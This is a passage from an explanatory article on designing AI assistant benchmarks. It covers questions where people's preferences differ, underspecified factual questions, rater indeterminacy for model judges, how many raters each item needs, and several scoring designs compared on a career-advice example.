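The human ranking reversed for two of the three pairs between the standard and adaptive settings. But the adaptive setting also gives the assistants a list of requirements, so it also tests how well they follow instructions. The middle setting is a better test of whether judges lacked information, because only the judges see the context. In that setting, the human ranking didn't reverse for any pair, while the model judges' ranking reversed for two and went from level to a clear lead for the third. The human results are based on fewer than 100 queries per pair, and Gemini's lead over GPT-4o in the standard setting, 40 wins to 33, could easily be chance.

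The same approach can show which users an assistant's default answers suit. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default answers were to different kinds of users. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the subject better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit users from Western cultures, those with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. On a small sample, human ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the evidence about income is weak.

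Most of this context is facts and tastes, but benchmark designers could use the same method for values. They could ask the career question twice, changing only whether the user cares more about security or worthwhile work, and check that the assistant changes its recommendation but not its forecasts.

### Factual questions with missing details

Benchmarks of factual questions have a similar problem, though values are rarely the cause. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a question in Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset. The question doesn't specify which championship, which year or what "richest" means. The dataset's answer is Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, counted as wrong.

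The researchers used a small language model to classify 3,824 questions from four datasets. The share it labelled as underspecified ranged from 15.9 per cent in TriviaQA to 53.4 per cent in FRAMES. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote those questions to make them specific, and each model answered the questions the other had rewritten. The scores below are F1 percentages, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the dataset's answer.

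| Dataset | GPT-4o, original → rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 38.8 → 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 41.2 → 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 76.0 → 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 37.1 → 46.5 |

The researchers acknowledge that these gains are an upper limit, because the models that rewrote the questions could see the dataset's answers. The rewritten questions shared few words with those answers, but a rewrite can hint at an answer without repeating its words. Rewriting some clear questions in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from hints.

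The classifier was correct on about 77 per cent of 150 questions that an expert had checked. If it wrongly flagged 16 per cent of clear questions as underspecified, it would produce the TriviaQA figure even if that dataset had no underspecified questions. The FRAMES figure of over 50 per cent is harder to explain by errors alone.

Some flagged questions are faulty. One asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride", and the dataset's answer is Mendelssohn. Those are two different pieces. Mendelssohn wrote the first and Wagner wrote the second, and Gemini answered Wagner. Rewriting the question to fit Mendelssohn would raise the score, but Gemini's answer to the original question was at least as defensible as the dataset's.

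### When more than one rating is reasonable

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which a careful rater could consider several ratings correct. Most rating tasks make people pick one, but the researchers recommend asking for a "response set" of every rating the person finds reasonable.

Forcing people to choose one reply can hide the fact that some would accept either. Suppose 40 per cent of people find only reply A acceptable, 20 per cent only B, and 40 per cent either. If everyone in the last group picks A, A wins 80 to 20. If they all pick B, B wins 60 to 40, although nobody's opinion has changed. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices alone can't reveal which sets of replies raters would accept, even if raters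 make no mistakes.

Whether raters must pick one answer (a forced choice) or can mark every answer they find reasonable (a response set) matters when developers choose a model judge by how often it agrees with people, because models and people may settle doubtful cases differently. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that, in the worst case, judges selected using forced choices performed 31 per cent worse than judges selected using response sets.

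The earlier version also shows that which model is the best judge can depend on information nobody collected. In its case study of toxic comments, raters had to pick one label, so the researchers had to assume how often people who hadn't picked "toxic" would have accepted that label too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge under some assumptions and Mistral Small under others.

A simple remedy is to add a "both are reasonable" option and tell raters when to use it. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

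### How many people should rate each item?

How a benchmark should treat these requests depends on what it measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and another whose answers were noisier. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to see when a statistical test could tell the models apart.

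Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. Adding raters helps more than adding items when a benchmark compares the full range of opinion, though adding items generally helps more when it only checks whether a model matches the majority. For each of the five datasets, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

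Other estimates are much higher. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a benchmark with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, when it measured the average error in predicting people's scores.

The total number of ratings needed also rises if the same people rate many items, because a strict rater affects all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by resampling whole batches of comments together with their raters. The number of ratings needed then rose from 500 to 2,500 for majority-vote accuracy on a dataset of toxic comments.

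Even these numbers are probably too low for comparing two leading assistants. They come from tests in which the researchers randomly altered 30 per cent of the weaker model's responses, a larger difference than a developer would usually need to detect. Some of the designs that need the fewest ratings also include very few conversations. On one dataset of chatbot conversations, 1,000 ratings were enough if 100 people each rated the same ten conversations, but ten conversations can't represent the range of things people ask an assistant.

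### One career question under four designs

Suppose 25 people compare two replies to "Should I change careers?" Fifteen prefer the advice to stay and ten prefer the advice to leave. Assume that they disagree only because of their values, and that the advice each person prefers is the right advice for them. A standard benchmark records "stay" as the winner. There are four alternatives:

- **Drop the item.** Nobody gets a score for it.
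- **Add context.** The benchmark poses the question for a user who puts security first and again for one who puts worthwhile work first, and weights the results 60/40.
- **Match the distribution.** The score is 1 − ½ Σ|*P*(*m*) − *Q*(*m*)|, where *P*(*m*) is the share of people who chose answer *m* and *Q*(*m*) is how often the assistant gives it. The sum is the distance that *Forest vs Tree* calls total variation.
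- **Accept a defensible set.** Advice to stay, advice to leave and a conditional reply all get full marks if their facts are right.

The table shows how five assistants would score. Only the last design checks facts here, although designers could add a check to the others.

| Assistant | One winner | Drop | Add context | Match distribution | Defensible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says stay | 1 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
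| Always says leave | 0 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Says stay 60% of the time, at random | 0.60 | – | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the user's values, or gives a conditional reply if it doesn't know them | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always says stay, but gets the pension calculation wrong | 1 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The assistant that adapts to the user gets no credit under the standard design, because its conditional reply isn't the recorded winner. Only adding context distinguishes this assistant from all the others. Adding context takes more work, because someone has to write realistic contexts and decide which answer suits each. Like value profiles, it is also unsuitable for disagreements about what an assistant should do regardless of who the user is.

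Scoring assistants on how closely their answers match the distribution of human answers gives the best score to one that advises people at random. This design makes more sense for testing a model judge or reward model, which is meant to predict what people would say. It also needs many raters. If 60 per cent of the population favours staying, a model that predicts this exactly would score 0.77 on average against the votes of three people, and 0.92 against the votes of 25.

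Researchers should also compare distributions item by item, not just overall. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that showing model judges example essays brought their marks closer to the human average but did not improve their ranking of the essays. The human markers barely agreed on a ranking, with an average correlation of 0.05, so the models had little consensus to match.

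The defensible set doesn't reward adapting to the user, but it still catches the pension error. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses this design in a subset called Ties, where a request has several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one. It also gets credit if

(lowest correct score − highest incorrect score) > (highest correct score − lowest correct score),

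so that the gap between right and wrong is larger than any gap among the right answers. An assistant trained on such scores has more reason to avoid mistakes than to settle on one favourite answer.

For questions about values, the hard part is deciding which answers to accept. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first decide whether an issue has a broad legal, scientific or ethical consensus. If it does, an answer must follow that consensus. If not, they check whether the answer leaves out important viewpoints, pushes one side or disregards local laws and cultural feelings, rather than which position it takes.

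That approach is sensible for public controversies but less suited to personal advice. A user who has said that worthwhile work matters most may find a clear recommendation to leave more helpful than a balanced survey of views on careers. People can also disagree about whether an issue has a consensus, so the benchmark still involves value judgments, though this design at least makes them explicit.

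### Why contested items are worth keeping

Dropping an item is the right choice if the request is faulty or nobody has a real preference between the responses. Zhang and colleagues go further and recommend that tests of general ability include only requests on which annotators largely agree. Their main concern is that a judge that always favours compliance will lower an assistant's score for following a reasonable policy, and that concern is fair.

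But applying this rule widely would make a benchmark unrepresentative of real use. It would remove 39 per cent of MultiPref if applied to every pair with diverging preferences, and more than half of the queries Malaviya and colleagues collected if applied to every query that needed more context. Too few requests for advice would remain, so developers would have little reason to improve how assistants handle them.

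Dropping contested requests can also change which assistant ranks first. Suppose assistant A scores 80 per cent on uncontested requests and 30 per cent on contested ones, while B scores 78 and 60 per cent. If a quarter of requests are contested, B leads by 73.5 to 67.5 per cent overall. Without the contested requests, A leads by 80 to 78, even though B would serve users better.

Researchers may leave out contested items even when a benchmark was designed to include them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of reward models, left out the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 (102 of 1,865 cases) because the study's set-up required one chosen response and three rejected ones. That is understandable for a single experiment, but if many researchers do the same, published results will mostly show how well reward models pick a single best response.

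Benchmark designers could keep contested requests and report scores on them separately. They could check single replies against a set of defensible answers, and add context to the requests to test whether an assistant adapts. To combine the scores for contested and uncontested requests into one ranking, they would have to decide how much weight contested requests deserve, which depends on how often people make them.
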